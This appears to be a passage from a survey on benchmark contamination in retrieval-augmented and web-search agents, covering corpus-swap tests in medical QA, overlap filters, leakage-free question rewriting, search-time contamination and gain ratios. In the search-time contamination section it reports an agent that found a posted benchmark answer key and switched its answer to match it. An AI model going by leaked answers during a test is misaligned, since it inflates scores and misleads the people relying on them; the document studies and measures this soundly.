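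Xiong and colleagues also ran GPT-3.5 with each corpus separately. The scores below are for retrieval with BM25, a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight.

| Corpus | Passages | PubMedQA | BioASQ | Average of the three examination sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.00 | 74.27 | 64.40 |
| PubMed | 23.9 million | 66.20 | 88.51 | 63.82 |
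| StatPearls | 301,200 | 27.60 | 60.36 | 64.06 |
| Textbooks | 125,800 | 30.20 | 60.03 | 65.08 |
| Wikipedia | 29.9 million | 26.40 | 71.36 | 63.65 |

The choice of corpus changed the average score on the examination sets by less than 1.5 points, but it changed the PubMedQA score by almost 40. Corpus size doesn't explain the difference, because the Wikipedia collection has more passages than PubMed and gave the lowest PubMedQA score.

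On both PubMed sets, GPT-3.5 scored lower with every replacement corpus than with no retrieval. The prompt included an instruction to answer using the relevant documents. On PubMedQA, where the options are "yes", "no" and "maybe", a model that finds nothing relevant may well choose "maybe". The 38.6-point difference between PubMed and StatPearls therefore combines the benefit of the right documents with the harm from the wrong ones. The 30.2-point difference between PubMed and no retrieval is a better estimate of the benefit.

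The swap doesn't show whether GPT-3.5 needed the gold abstract itself or only some research on the same subject, since none of the replacement collections is both large and biomedical. Removing the gold abstracts from the corpus would settle this, but Xiong and colleagues did not run that test. Their other results suggest that the gold abstract accounted for most of the improvement. The search ranked it first for 79.6% of PubMedQA questions, and accuracy was already high when the model received a single passage and fell as they added more.

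Questions written from an abstract probably repeat much of its wording, which makes that abstract unusually easy to find. O'Hare (2026), in *The Copy Ceiling*, measured a similar effect in a system that searches a knowledge base built for O'Hare's own research. For questions generated from the knowledge base, the retrieved text contained 96.4% of the reference answers. When O'Hare rephrased the questions to avoid the knowledge base's vocabulary, this fell to 32.8%. The system searched by matching words in titles, so one that searches by meaning would probably lose less. Rerunning a benchmark with rephrased questions is still an easy extra check if the question writers were looking at the source.

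### Medical retrieval since 2024

More recent studies have found the same concentration of gains. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested five open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on ten medical question sets using four corpora. Retrieval usually changed scores by no more than one or two points. The clear exception was BioASQ with PubMed abstracts as the corpus. Written answers were scored with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with the reference answer. Llama-3.1-70B gained most, rising from 21.93 without retrieval to 28.98 with PubMed. With textbooks or either of two collections of online health answers, it reached only 23.58 to 24.71, so about 4 to 5 points of the 7-point gain were specific to PubMed.

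This model's average over all seven sets with written answers rose by 0.44 points. BioASQ added 1.01 points, and the other six sets together subtracted 0.57. GPT-4 showed the same pattern on MIRAGE, although the BioASQ set in this study had only 80 questions. On multiple-choice examinations, retrieval from PubMed lowered the average score of four of the five models.

Having the source in the corpus doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. Nourbakhsh and colleagues selected 100 PubMedQA questions for which every search method had found passages that an automatic judge considered sufficient. Without documents, Llama-3.1-70B scored 41% and Qwen2.5-72B scored 38%. With passages retrieved by BM25, Llama rose to 66% but Qwen fell to 35%. When the researchers mixed in 20 unrelated documents, the scores dropped to 26% and 25%. A corpus test can therefore miss source overlap if the model is bad at using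 the passages it retrieves.

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why examination questions gain so little from retrieval. In the study, 18 medical experts judged the passages that a search of PubMed, textbooks, clinical guidelines and other sources returned for 200 questions. Only 22% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and only 15% for questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Those questions describe a patient's history and symptoms in detail, and a search can easily match the details without finding anything that helps answer the question. Standard retrieval lowered GPT-4o's scores on MedQA, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, no matter how many passages the model received.

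Better retrieval can improve examination scores, though. Kim and colleagues trained a filter to discard irrelevant passages and used the model's first answer as a new search query. With both changes, GPT-4o gained up to 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on the harder MedXpertQA, while Llama-3.1-8B gained up to 12.0 and 8.2. These are the best results among runs with different numbers of passages, so they somewhat overstate the benefit. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) also reports a significant improvement on MedQA, using a corpus of textbooks.

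Such gains are better evidence than a gain on PubMedQA that retrieval helps with medical questions in general, because the examination questions don't each come from one stored document. But the models in the Kim and Nourbakhsh studies date from 2024 or earlier. The leading models of late 2026 probably store more medical knowledge and may also be less affected by irrelevant passages, so the size of their gains or losses may differ.

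### What an overlap filter removes

PubMedQA and BioASQ list their gold documents, but most collections of web text come with no such list. Researchers working with very large corpora usually filter by overlapping text instead.

An early example is RETRO, a language model that searches a database of 1.75 trillion tokens while predicting text (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021, *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*). RETRO divides text into chunks of 64 tokens and looks up stored passages similar to each chunk. It then uses those passages, and the text that followed them in the original documents, to predict the next chunk.

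On Wikitext103, a test of how well a model predicts Wikipedia articles, letting the model search this database reduced its perplexity from 22.96 to 3.92. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. With only Wikipedia in the database, perplexity was 18.97. The researchers had tried to delete the test articles, and they attributed part of the improvement to partial copies that their filter had missed.

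To measure how much such copies helped, they found the ten stored passages closest to each test chunk and the longest run of tokens that the chunk shared with any of them. For a run of *s* tokens and a chunk of *m* tokens, the overlap is

*r* = *s* / *m*

Borgeaud and colleagues then scored the model only on chunks with *r* below a chosen limit and lowered the limit step by step. RETRO's advantage over an ordinary model shrank, which confirms that RETRO was using the copies. But RETRO still did better at a limit of 12.5%, where a 64-token chunk shares at most about eight consecutive tokens with the database. They took this as a sign that RETRO could both copy the retrieved text and generalize from it.

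Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, disputed this after looking at single tokens instead of chunks. They trained a smaller RETRO on about 2.5% as much data as the original and measured its prediction error with and without retrieval. For each token, they counted how many consecutive tokens, ending with that one, also appeared in a retrieved passage. Retrieval reduced the error by 11% overall, almost entirely on tokens that appeared in the retrieved passages. On the remaining tokens, retrieval made predictions very slightly worse. A chunk within the eight-token limit can still share many shorter runs with the retrieved passages, and the model benefited from copying those.

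This result is good evidence that Borgeaud and colleagues' filter was too coarse to support their conclusion. It is weaker evidence that RETRO only copies, because it partly follows from how Norlund and colleagues sorted the tokens. A passage that helps a model predict the word "gravity" usually contains "gravity", which counts as overlap. Such copying can make a model look better than it is in a test of language modeling. But a model that answers "gravity" to a question about rain because it found the word in a relevant passage is doing what its users want.

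Shao and colleagues applied stricter filters to a database of 1.4 trillion tokens. Their default filter removed near-identical documents, including any that shared a run of 32 words with the reference text. The strictest removed any document that shared a run of eight. For Llama-2 7B, stricter filtering greatly reduced but did not eliminate the gain in language modeling, and it hardly changed the question-answering score on Natural Questions.

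Shao and colleagues suggest that the database contained few leaked copies of Natural Questions. They are probably right, but source overlap could still have affected the result. The answers are often only a few words long, so a Wikipedia passage can state one without sharing eight consecutive words with the test item. Such an overlap filter removes leaked test items but leaves their source in the database. Shao and colleagues' corpus swap, also with Llama-2 7B, shows how much the source mattered.

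| Corpus | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 64.1 |
| PubMed | 26.7 | 64.5 |
| Books | 28.0 | 70.5 |
| 2018 Wikipedia | 34.6 | 72.6 |
| Full database, including Wikipedia | 34.6 | 77.0 |

On Natural Questions, retrieving from Wikipedia alone gave the whole 8-point gain, and adding more than a trillion tokens of other text gave no further improvement. Shao and colleagues point out that the dataset's annotators took the answers from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. RETRO also retrieved from Wikipedia when it scored 45.5% on the same questions, compared with 30.4% for a similar model without retrieval.

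TriviaQA's gain depended much less on Wikipedia. Books alone gave 6.4 points, Wikipedia gave 8.5, and the full database gave 12.9. This is consistent with its questions coming from quiz enthusiasts, who ask about things that many books and web pages mention. A provenance table lists Wikipedia as containing the evidence for both datasets, but swapping the database shows that this matters far less for TriviaQA than for the other dataset.

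### Questions that a model can't answer from memory

A removal or swap test works poorly when the closed-book score is already high, because a model that remembers the answer doesn't need the document. In *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that without any documents, GPT-5 answered at least half of the questions in samples from three common benchmarks. Their method, SeedRG, rewrites the questions so that memory doesn't help.

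A program replaces the names in the question, the supporting passages and the answer with unfamiliar ones of the same type. For example, a question about the nationality of the lead singer of the Hurlingham Reggae Band becomes one about the lead singer of "Mellow Vibes Harmony", and the answer changes from "Italian-Scottish" to "Galician-Welsh". The program checks that the chain of facts leading to the answer still has the same structure. It then asks a model the new question three times without documents and discards it if any response is correct.

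| GPT-5's accuracy | Original, no documents | SeedRG, no documents | Original, gold passages | SeedRG, gold passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 50.0% | 1.4% | 83.8% | 43.2% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 62.9% | 11.4% | 82.9% | 57.1% |
| QASC (multiple choice) | 75.0% | 14.0% | 93.0% | 85.0% |

The closed-book scores fell sharply, as intended. But the last two columns cast doubt on Liu and colleagues' claim that SeedRG preserves difficulty. On HotpotQA, GPT-5's score fell 40 points even when it received the right passages. Some of the rewritten passages may no longer support the answer clearly, or GPT-5 may have been using its memory to fill gaps in the original ones. Either way, the difference between a system's scores on the original and rewritten versions is not a clean measure of how much it relied on memory.

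The rewritten questions are more useful for comparing retrieval systems. Four systems that used GPT-5 scored between 83.8% and 86.5% on the original HotpotQA sample, and between 29.7% and 47.3% on the rewritten one. The sample has 74 questions, so the best and worst systems were two questions apart on the original version and 13 apart on the rewritten one. Small differences on the rewritten sample still mean little. The best system answered three more questions correctly than GPT-5 did with the gold passages, which should have been the upper limit.

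SeedRG prevents the model from answering from memory, but its questions and corpus still overlap because every rewritten question comes with rewritten passages that contain its answer. Like KILT scores, its scores therefore don't measure performance on questions that the corpus can't answer.

### When the overlap is legitimate

Researchers disagree about whether it is a flaw for the corpus to contain the questions' source. Retrieval is meant to find the right document, and Xiong and colleagues recommend choosing a corpus to suit the task. A research librarian with access to PubMed will have the relevant abstracts in the corpus, so a test that deletes them measures a situation the librarian rarely faces. For the librarian, GPT-4's 31-point gain on PubMedQA is a fair indication of how much retrieval can help.

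The same result can mislead when someone uses it to support a wider claim. Xiong and colleagues describe MIRAGE's average as showing "how a given system performs on medical QA in general". GPT-4's average rose by 6.53 points while its score fell on all three examination sets, so the average is misleading for anyone whose questions resemble an examination case. Shao and colleagues similarly warn that matching a corpus closely to one task limits how general the system is.

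A test on a different collection can mislead even people who will search their own documents. Cho and Lee wrote questions that each needed four facts and checked whether a strong search method returned all the necessary passages in its top ten results. It did so for 66.4% of questions on Wikipedia, 27.9% on patents, 8.5% on company filings and 5.0% on US law. Company filings and statutes repeat phrases across documents, which makes it hard to pick out the right one.

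Overlap is legitimate when users will search the same corpus and the answers to their questions are in single stored documents about as often as the benchmark's are. The first condition is usually easy to check. For the second, a developer can collect a sample of real questions, perhaps a hundred, and have someone who knows the subject look for a stored document that states each answer. Let *q* be the share of questions with such a document. The developer then sorts the benchmark questions in the same way and measures the gain from retrieval separately for those with a document (*G*₁) and those without (*G*₀). The expected gain for users is

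*q* × *G*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *G*₀

GPT-4's results on MIRAGE give a rough illustration. If the two PubMed sets represent questions with a document and the three examination sets represent those without, *G*₁ is 19.63 points and *G*₀ is −2.20. Two of the five sets come from PubMed, so *q* is 40% in MIRAGE's average, and the formula reproduces the published gain of 6.53 points. For users with a document for 20% of their questions, the expected gain is 2.2 points. At 10% it is about zero, and below that they would do better without this retrieval system. The real figures would differ somewhat because textbooks state the answers to some examination questions.

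For patients' questions, *q* may be fairly low. Kim and colleagues included 100 real patient questions in their study, and for a quarter of them the search returned no relevant passage in its top 16. The top 16 passages together supported 40% of the statements that a correct answer had to include. Some of the missing statements may have been elsewhere in the corpus, so the 40% figure depends on the quality of the search as well as the contents of the corpus.

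O'Hare's study offers an easy way to automate some of the sorting. It scores the retrieved text as though it were the answer, counting how many of the expected names appear in it. This "copy baseline" was 96.4%. Ten models averaged 26.5% without the text and about 92% with it, and all ten scored below the copy baseline even with the text. When the text lacked a name, the models supplied it only three times in the whole experiment.

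A high copy baseline doesn't prove that a model just copied. One document might say that a project uses a certain module, and another might say which component that module needs. The component's name is then in the text, but the model still has to connect the two facts to choose it. Questions like this belong with those that no single document answers. A program that only looks for the answer's name would misclassify them, so a person should check at least a sample.

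A company that wants its system to answer questions about events or research not yet in the corpus should quote the score with the gold documents removed, because its users will often ask before anyone has written the relevant document.

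## Evaluating agents that search the live web

An agent that searches the live web has no fixed retrieval corpus, so testers can't list everything it might read or delete the gold documents and rerun the test. Search results also change from week to week. The agent is often supposed to find the page a question was based on, but it may also find the question itself or a copy of the whole benchmark with its answer key. *Search-time contamination* occurs when an agent finds benchmark questions, their context or their answers on the web during a test. Filtering the training data doesn't prevent this contamination, which can affect even benchmarks released after the model finished training.

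### The first measurements

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) gave the first account of the problem. It tested three search agents made by Perplexity on SimpleQA, the graduate-level science test GPQA, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by specialists. A program flagged a question if the agent retrieved a web address containing both the benchmark's name and "huggingface". Hugging Face is a site where researchers share datasets.

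The program flagged about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1.0% to 1.2% of SimpleQA questions and 1.9% to 4.2% of GPQA attempts. In one log, an agent worked out an answer to an HLE question, compared it with the one in a posted copy of the test, and switched to the posted answer.

On HLE, one agent scored over 10 points higher on flagged questions than on the rest, and another about 20 points higher. On GPQA, the agents did no better on flagged questions. Both comparisons are reliable only if flagged and unflagged questions are equally hard. Han and colleagues tested this by rerunning the flagged questions with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. One agent's accuracy also fell on GPQA, where the first comparison had shown no benefit. The flagged GPQA questions were probably harder for that agent, which hid the effect of the leak.

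A 15-point drop on 3.4% of the questions changes the total score by only half a point. But the program could recognize copies only on Hugging Face, so the researchers also limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell again. Some of the later pages may have been copies or discussions of the questions, but others may have been ordinary new articles. The date filter also missed pages without a recorded date. The rates vary by agent, and agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

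### Three kinds of leak in medical tests

In June 2026, a study of six medical benchmarks looked well beyond Hugging Face. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, mainly tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba whose logs show every search, page visit and reasoning step. They distinguished three levels of leak:

- A *metadata leak* is a search result whose address points to a benchmark or exam site, whether or not the agent opens it. A program compares addresses with a list of patterns, such as dataset names and the flashcard site Quizlet.
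- A *context leak* is a page containing the question's wording or the passage behind it, but not the answer. A program finds the longest run of text that the page shares with the question and divides its length by the length of the question.
- An *answer leak* is a page containing both the question and the reference answer. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judges whether the page has long verbatim stretches of the question together with the correct answer. A similar question about a patient of a different age doesn't count.

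The address patterns include ordinary words such as "question" and "test", so a page about blood tests could count as a metadata leak. This detector flagged between 30% and 74% of the questions in each set, which is so many that a flag alone is weak evidence of a leak.

The answer-leak detector is better. When people checked its detections on MedQA, a set of US licensing questions, about 95% were correct. On the first 160 questions of Medbullets, a set of practice questions, all its detections were correct and it found 83% of the leaks that people found, though the 83% is based on a dozen leaks at most. The researchers report no such check for the other two detectors.

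The table shows how often the agent found an answer leak and how it scored. These figures are calculated from the published counts and percentages. For MedMCQA and MMLU, the researchers kept only the longer half of the questions, because short ones are more likely to test simple recall.

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer leaks | Accuracy with an answer leak | Accuracy on the rest | Accuracy on all, search off |
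|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 94.9% | 84.7% | 72.5% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 97.6% | 94.4% | 92.0% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 88.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 97.1% | 91.1% | 89.0% |
| HLE, biology and chemistry | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 100% | 23.3% | 15.4% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 73.9% | 40.3% | 28.5% |

The agent found posted answers to nearly a quarter of the MedMCQA questions, which come from Indian medical entrance exams. Exam-preparation sites and forums have been copying questions like these for years. The three sets from 2025 (Medbullets, MedXpertQA and HLE) had far fewer leaked answers, but so did MedQA, which dates from 2020.

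Wang and colleagues write that accuracy passes 95% after an answer leak, however hard the task. This is true or very nearly true for four of the sets, although HLE had only three leaked questions. On MedXpertQA, where each question has ten options, the agent still got about a quarter of the leaked questions wrong. One possible reason is that websites sometimes list the options in a different order, which at first misled the agent in some cases.

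### Why the totals change so little

The effect of answer leaks on a benchmark score is

inflation = share of questions with a leak × (accuracy with the leak − accuracy on the same questions without it)

On MedQA, the agent found leaked answers online for 2.7% of the questions, so the leaks can't have added more than 2.7 points to its score. It scored 91.1% on the other questions. If it would have done equally well on the leaked questions without those answers, the leaks added about 0.2 points.

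Google's Gemini Deep Research is a more extreme case. For 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions, it visited a page containing both the question and the answer. But it scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so all its searching, including visits to those pages, added only two points.

Inflation could be largest on MedMCQA. If the agent would have scored 84.7% on the leaked questions without the leaks, as it did on the rest, the inflation is 2.5 points. But an agent that is stuck searches for longer and may paste the question into the search box, so the leaked questions may be harder than the rest. On the 115 MedMCQA questions for which the agent found the wording but not the answer, it scored only 61.7%. If it would have scored the same on the leaked questions without the leaks, the inflation is about 8 points. Rerunning the leaked questions with the leaking pages blocked, as in the Hugging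 Face experiment, would narrow the range.

Wang and colleagues' best-known figure, that leaks inflate HLE scores by up to 4%, is hard to defend. It appears to come from subtracting the agent's score on questions without a metadata leak (20.8%) from its overall score (24.8%). But only three of the 149 questions had an answer leak, which could add at most two points. The same subtraction gives −1.5 points for MedQA and −2.9 for MedMCQA, which would mean that leaks lowered those scores.

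The logs give more direct evidence that the agent used the answers it found. On MedQA, its current answer was correct 8% of the time at the step when it reached a page containing the answer, and 90% of the time one step later. The 8% is low partly because the researchers counted steps where the agent had not yet given an answer as wrong.

An agent that searches a narrower set of sources has fewer leaks to find, unless the test questions were drawn from those sources. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to use curated sources such as PubMed, found no answer leaks on 100 MedQA questions. On 100 PubMedQA questions, the paper reports the agent's leak rate as 65% in one place and 78% in another. The agent probably found the abstracts the questions were drawn from, which is source overlap rather than a leaked test.

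### Answering from memory while searching

A search agent can also score high without finding much. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions meant to require long searches. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes how people wrote questions that were hard to solve but had short, easily checked answers. One question asks for a 1990s television series whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, an immigrant from the Caribbean, and the child of a long-serving law enforcement officer. The writers confirmed that models of the time couldn't solve the questions, even with browsing.

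Newer models can answer many BrowseComp questions from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) reports that MiniMax M2.5, an open Chinese model, answered 44.5% of them correctly in at least one of four attempts without any tools. Its training data may have included leaked answers or may have covered television and other common topics well.

The researchers then had six models search BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the test with a fixed corpus in which people have labeled the documents that support each answer. They removed all the supporting documents from the index and left the irrelevant and misleading ones. Average success fell from 26.1% without tools to 6.2% when the models searched this index. The table's first two score columns count a question as correct if any of four attempts succeeded, and the next two average the four attempts.

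| Model | BrowseComp, no tools | Search with evidence removed | BrowseComp, live search | LiveBrowseComp, live search | Fall with live search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
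| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 |

*LiveBrowseComp* concludes that the agents mostly use search to confirm what they already suspect, and struggle when they can't. The agents' logs partly support this. More than half of the search queries started from an idea that first appeared in the agent's reasoning, not in a document. When a search returned supporting evidence, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

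But the instructions also differed between the two runs. Without tools, the prompt told the models to make their best educated guess when uncertain. The standard search prompt told them to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that drops a correct guess because it can't find support for it is following that instruction. Repeating the test with the same advice about guessing in both runs would show how much of the 20-point fall this explains. Working search still added 28.5 points to MiniMax M2.5's success rate on BrowseComp and 49.4 points to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

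### Questions about the last 90 days

To limit how much models could rely on memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions, each with at least one clue that depends on a fact from the previous 90 days. They started from databases of news, films, games, software flaws, sports and earthquakes, and left out widely reported events. The answer can be older than the clue, as in one question that starts with a software flaw disclosed in 2026 and leads to a 2020 flaw in an email marketing tool.

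Other people checked that each answer was correct and seemed to be the only one. They discarded a question if older pages could replace all the recent evidence, or if any of three testers solved it within half an hour.

Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the 11 models tested scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper's summary gives the difference as about 25 to 40 points, but its results table shows falls of 13.8 to 35.8 points, averaging 28.6.

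A separate group of people tried questions from both sets and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time. This is good evidence that BrowseComp scores overstate how well agents find unfamiliar information.

The evidence that memory explains the whole difference is weaker. For five of the six models in the table, the score fell by more than the share of questions the model could answer without tools, even with four attempts. Memory can also help in other ways, such as by suggesting a television series to check, so the closed-book score isn't an upper limit on how much memory contributes. But MiniMax M2.5 could answer far more of the questions without tools than any other model in the table, and its score fell slightly less than GLM 5.1's.

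Recent, obscure pages may also be harder for the agents to find. All the agents used the same search service, which returned at most ten results per query. The human testers may have had less trouble with menus and database filters that the agents' page reader couldn't operate. If so, questions that were equally hard for people could still have been harder for the agents.

Leaked copies of BrowseComp could also have widened the gap. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) warn in *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* that papers, leaderboards and logs increasingly expose its questions and answers. Agents searching the live web could have found some of these copies, while no copies of the new questions existed yet. Running both sets of questions on one fixed index that contains the supporting pages for both, but no copies of the questions, would rule out both explanations.

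### Blocking sites and checking logs

The simplest remedy is to block the agent from opening sites that host benchmarks. In the Perplexity experiments, blocking Hugging Face lowered total scores only modestly, whereas turning search off cut one agent's HLE score by roughly two-thirds. Blocking one site therefore preserves most of the benefit of search, but the agent can still reach any answers leaked on other sites. In the medical study, answers appeared on so many exam sites, document-sharing sites and forums that no blocklist is likely to cover them all. A long blocklist also removes useful pages, since sites like GitHub and Facebook host much more than test questions.

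Checking an agent's logs can reveal leaks on sites that nobody thought to block. Han and colleagues recommend searching the retrieved pages for the exact test questions, then having a language model or a person review suspicious cases. This requires the full text of what the agent read, but many commercial agents show only a summary and a list of web addresses. Publishing the logs lets outsiders repeat the check, but it can also put the questions and answers back on the web, where other agents can find them.

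Log checks are most informative when testers then block the pages that contained answers, rerun the affected questions, and report both scores. If the agent finds another copy during the rerun, testers can block that too. Marking every leaked question wrong would be too harsh, as it is for recited questions. On MedMCQA, it would take away 23 points.

### Fixed collections of documents

Testers can avoid the live web by giving every agent the same documents. For *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model each BrowseComp question with its answer and asked it to find web pages supporting each clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence and looking for what was missing. Only 830 of the 1,266 questions remained, and these may be easier than average because people could find all their evidence. To make the search harder, the researchers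 split each question into about seven simpler ones and added pages that Google returned for them to the corpus, which has 100,195 documents in total.

Anyone can search a fixed corpus for copies of the questions, which isn't possible with the web. A fixed corpus also lets researchers measure the effect of the search tool. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with BM25, which matches words, and 70.1% with a tool that matches by meaning. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 69% with that second tool and 80% when it searched the files directly with terminal commands. An 11-point difference between two agents on this test may therefore come entirely from their search tools. However, a model can still answer from memory when the corpus is fixed.

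The main complaint about BrowseComp-Plus is that its corpus is too small. Yang and colleagues argue that the hard part of real search is ranking the right page above millions of similar ones, and that a corpus of 100,000 documents removes most of that difficulty. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* tested this on 100 questions by adding unrelated web pages. When the corpus doubled to 200,000 documents, the agent's accuracy fell by 13.6 points, and at 400,000 it was 37.5%. That agent had no index and scanned the files with terminal commands, so extra documents slowed it down more than they would an ordinary search engine. At the largest size, it ran out of permitted steps on 20 of the questions. The result supports the complaint but probably exaggerates the effect for agents that use an index.

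Yang and colleagues' alternative, BrowseComp-Wikipedia, has an index of 25.6 million documents and 232 BrowseComp questions that can be fully answered from English Wikipedia. This fixes the size of the corpus but creates another single-source benchmark. *CORE* (November 2026), a paper on search agents, uses the same questions but drops redirects and very short pages, which leaves 6.1 million Wikipedia articles. Scores from the two versions therefore aren't directly comparable.

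*CMASS* (2026) avoids both problems by pairing existing questions, including those from BrowseComp-Plus and HotpotQA, with ClimbMix, a general web collection of 553 million documents. Others assembled ClimbMix without these questions in mind. It has also been used to train nanochat, so researchers can compare what a model learned from the documents with what it can find by searching them.

### Private and dated questions

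An agent can't find a copy of a question that nobody has posted, but keeping questions private is difficult. HLE and GPQA are behind an access form on Hugging Face, but people with access posted open copies. Some also removed the *canary string*, a unique code that benchmark makers include so that developers can recognize the file and keep it out of training data. Even if a private set is well kept, an agent sends pieces of each question to a search company. Privacy also doesn't prevent source overlap.

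Questions about recent events limit both leaks and memory, but only for a while. The LiveBrowseComp questions are now public on Hugging Face, and a model trained since May 2026 may have learned the facts behind them. A score means little without the test date and the model's training cutoff. Replacing the questions every few months would be expensive because people write and check each one.

The way questions are written can also affect how a model's scores vary with the date of the material. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues examined the common finding that models do worse on material from after their training ended. Questions written by a language model and fill-in-the-blank questions taken from the same material produced very different patterns over time. A lower score on recent questions therefore does not prove that memory inflated the older score, so a human comparison like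 the one in LiveBrowseComp is worth the effort.

### What developers report

A benchmark's makers can't certify that a score is free of search-time contamination, because contamination depends on what the agent found in a given run. Angulo and colleagues therefore want whoever publishes a score to record what they did to prevent contamination in that run, with "unknown" as an acceptable entry. They don't count telling the model not to look up answers as a safeguard, because it works only if the model complies.

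Little public evidence shows how laboratories screen their web-search scores for contamination. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders read 41 documents, 21 from seven organizations and 20 evaluation papers. None of the documents dealt with all five types of contamination in their classification, which includes leaks into training and answers found during a test. The coders often disagreed, and their judgments about answers found during a test were among the least reliable, so readers can't tell from the audit how many developers check for them. If a developer publishes a web-search score without mentioning blocked sites or log checks, readers should treat the amount of contamination as unknown.

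## Deciding whether a reported gain is general

A developer who says that a new system beats an old one usually gives both systems' scores on a single test. To judge how general the improvement is, a reader also needs both scores on a test from another source. The *in-source gain* is the new system's score minus the old one's on in-source questions. The *out-of-source gain* is the same difference on out-of-source questions. Dividing one by the other gives

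gain ratio = out-of-source gain / in-source gain

A ratio near 1 means that almost all of the improvement carried over to the new source, and a ratio near 0 means that almost none did. The system in the earlier example gained six points on a Wikipedia test but only one on a newspaper test, so its ratio is 1/6, or about 0.17. The ratio can be high even when scores are much lower on the new source, as in the SQuAD replication.

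The ratio means little unless the in-source gain is clearly larger than chance variation would produce. If that gain is only half a point, a small change in any of the four scores can turn a ratio of 1 into 3 or −1. Developers should therefore publish both gains, not just the ratio.

### Points and log-odds

Percentage-point gains can be misleading near the top of the scale, where there is less room to improve. Suppose a method raises the in-source score from 60 to 80 and the out-of-source score from 90 to 95. The method halves the number of errors on both tests, but the gain ratio is only 5/20 = 0.25, which makes the transfer look poor.

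Log-odds reduce this problem. For a score *p*, written as a fraction,

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The log-odds of a score are zero at 50%, 2.20 at 90% and 2.94 at 95%. In the example, the gains in log-odds are 0.98 and 0.75, so their ratio is 0.76, compared with 0.25 when the gains are measured in percentage points. The probit scale that Miller and colleagues used for SQuAD works in much the same way.

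Log-odds can make weak evidence look strong when scores are near zero. If the in-source score rises from 50% to 70% and the out-of-source score from 2% to 4%, the ratio of the out-of-source gain to the in-source gain is 0.10 in percentage points and 0.84 in log-odds. The out-of-source score doubled, but on a test of 200 questions that is four more correct answers, which could easily be luck. Multiple-choice tests have a higher floor, because guessing among four options scores about 25%, and both scales need a correction for this.

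Both ratios are worth calculating. If they differ a lot, one of the tests is probably too easy or too hard for these systems, and using a better test would help more than refining the formula.

### A control without the source

A low ratio doesn't prove that the source caused the gain, because some tests are harder to improve on than others. Suppose training on Wikipedia text raises a model's score by 12 points on a Wikipedia test and 4 points on a newspaper test. The developer could train a control from the same starting model, for the same length of time, on text that contains neither source. If the control gains 4 points on each test, the Wikipedia text probably accounts for the other 8 points on the Wikipedia test. If the control also gains 12 and 4, the Wikipedia text explains little of the difference between the tests. For a retrieval system, the control can be the same system with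 the source removed from its corpus.

The training also has to contain something that could help on the second test. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks for agents that learn from experience, notes that when the training and test tasks have nothing in common, the lack of a gain doesn't show that the agent can't learn. But if the training tasks demonstrate the exact procedure needed in the test, a gain may come from reusing a template. *GDPevo* therefore records which scored steps in each test task have a counterpart in training, and what changes between them.

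### From physics textbooks to olympiad problems

*StudyBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both gains for several methods of improving a model with little or no human teaching. The training material was 11 physics textbooks. One test has 109 sub-problems, grouped into 88 problems, from the same textbooks, and the researchers deleted these problems and their solutions from the training material. The other has 280 sub-problems, grouped into 90 problems, from six physics and astronomy olympiads. A sub-problem counts as solved if any of eight attempts is correct.

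The largest textbook gain came from GEPA, a method that leaves the model itself unchanged. It repeatedly rewrites the instructions that accompany each problem and keeps the versions that work best on textbook exercises with known answers. With Qwen3-8B, GEPA raised sub-problem accuracy from 29.36% to 44.34% on the textbook test and from 56.43% to 58.57% on the olympiad test. The gain ratio is

in points: 2.14 / 14.98 = 0.14

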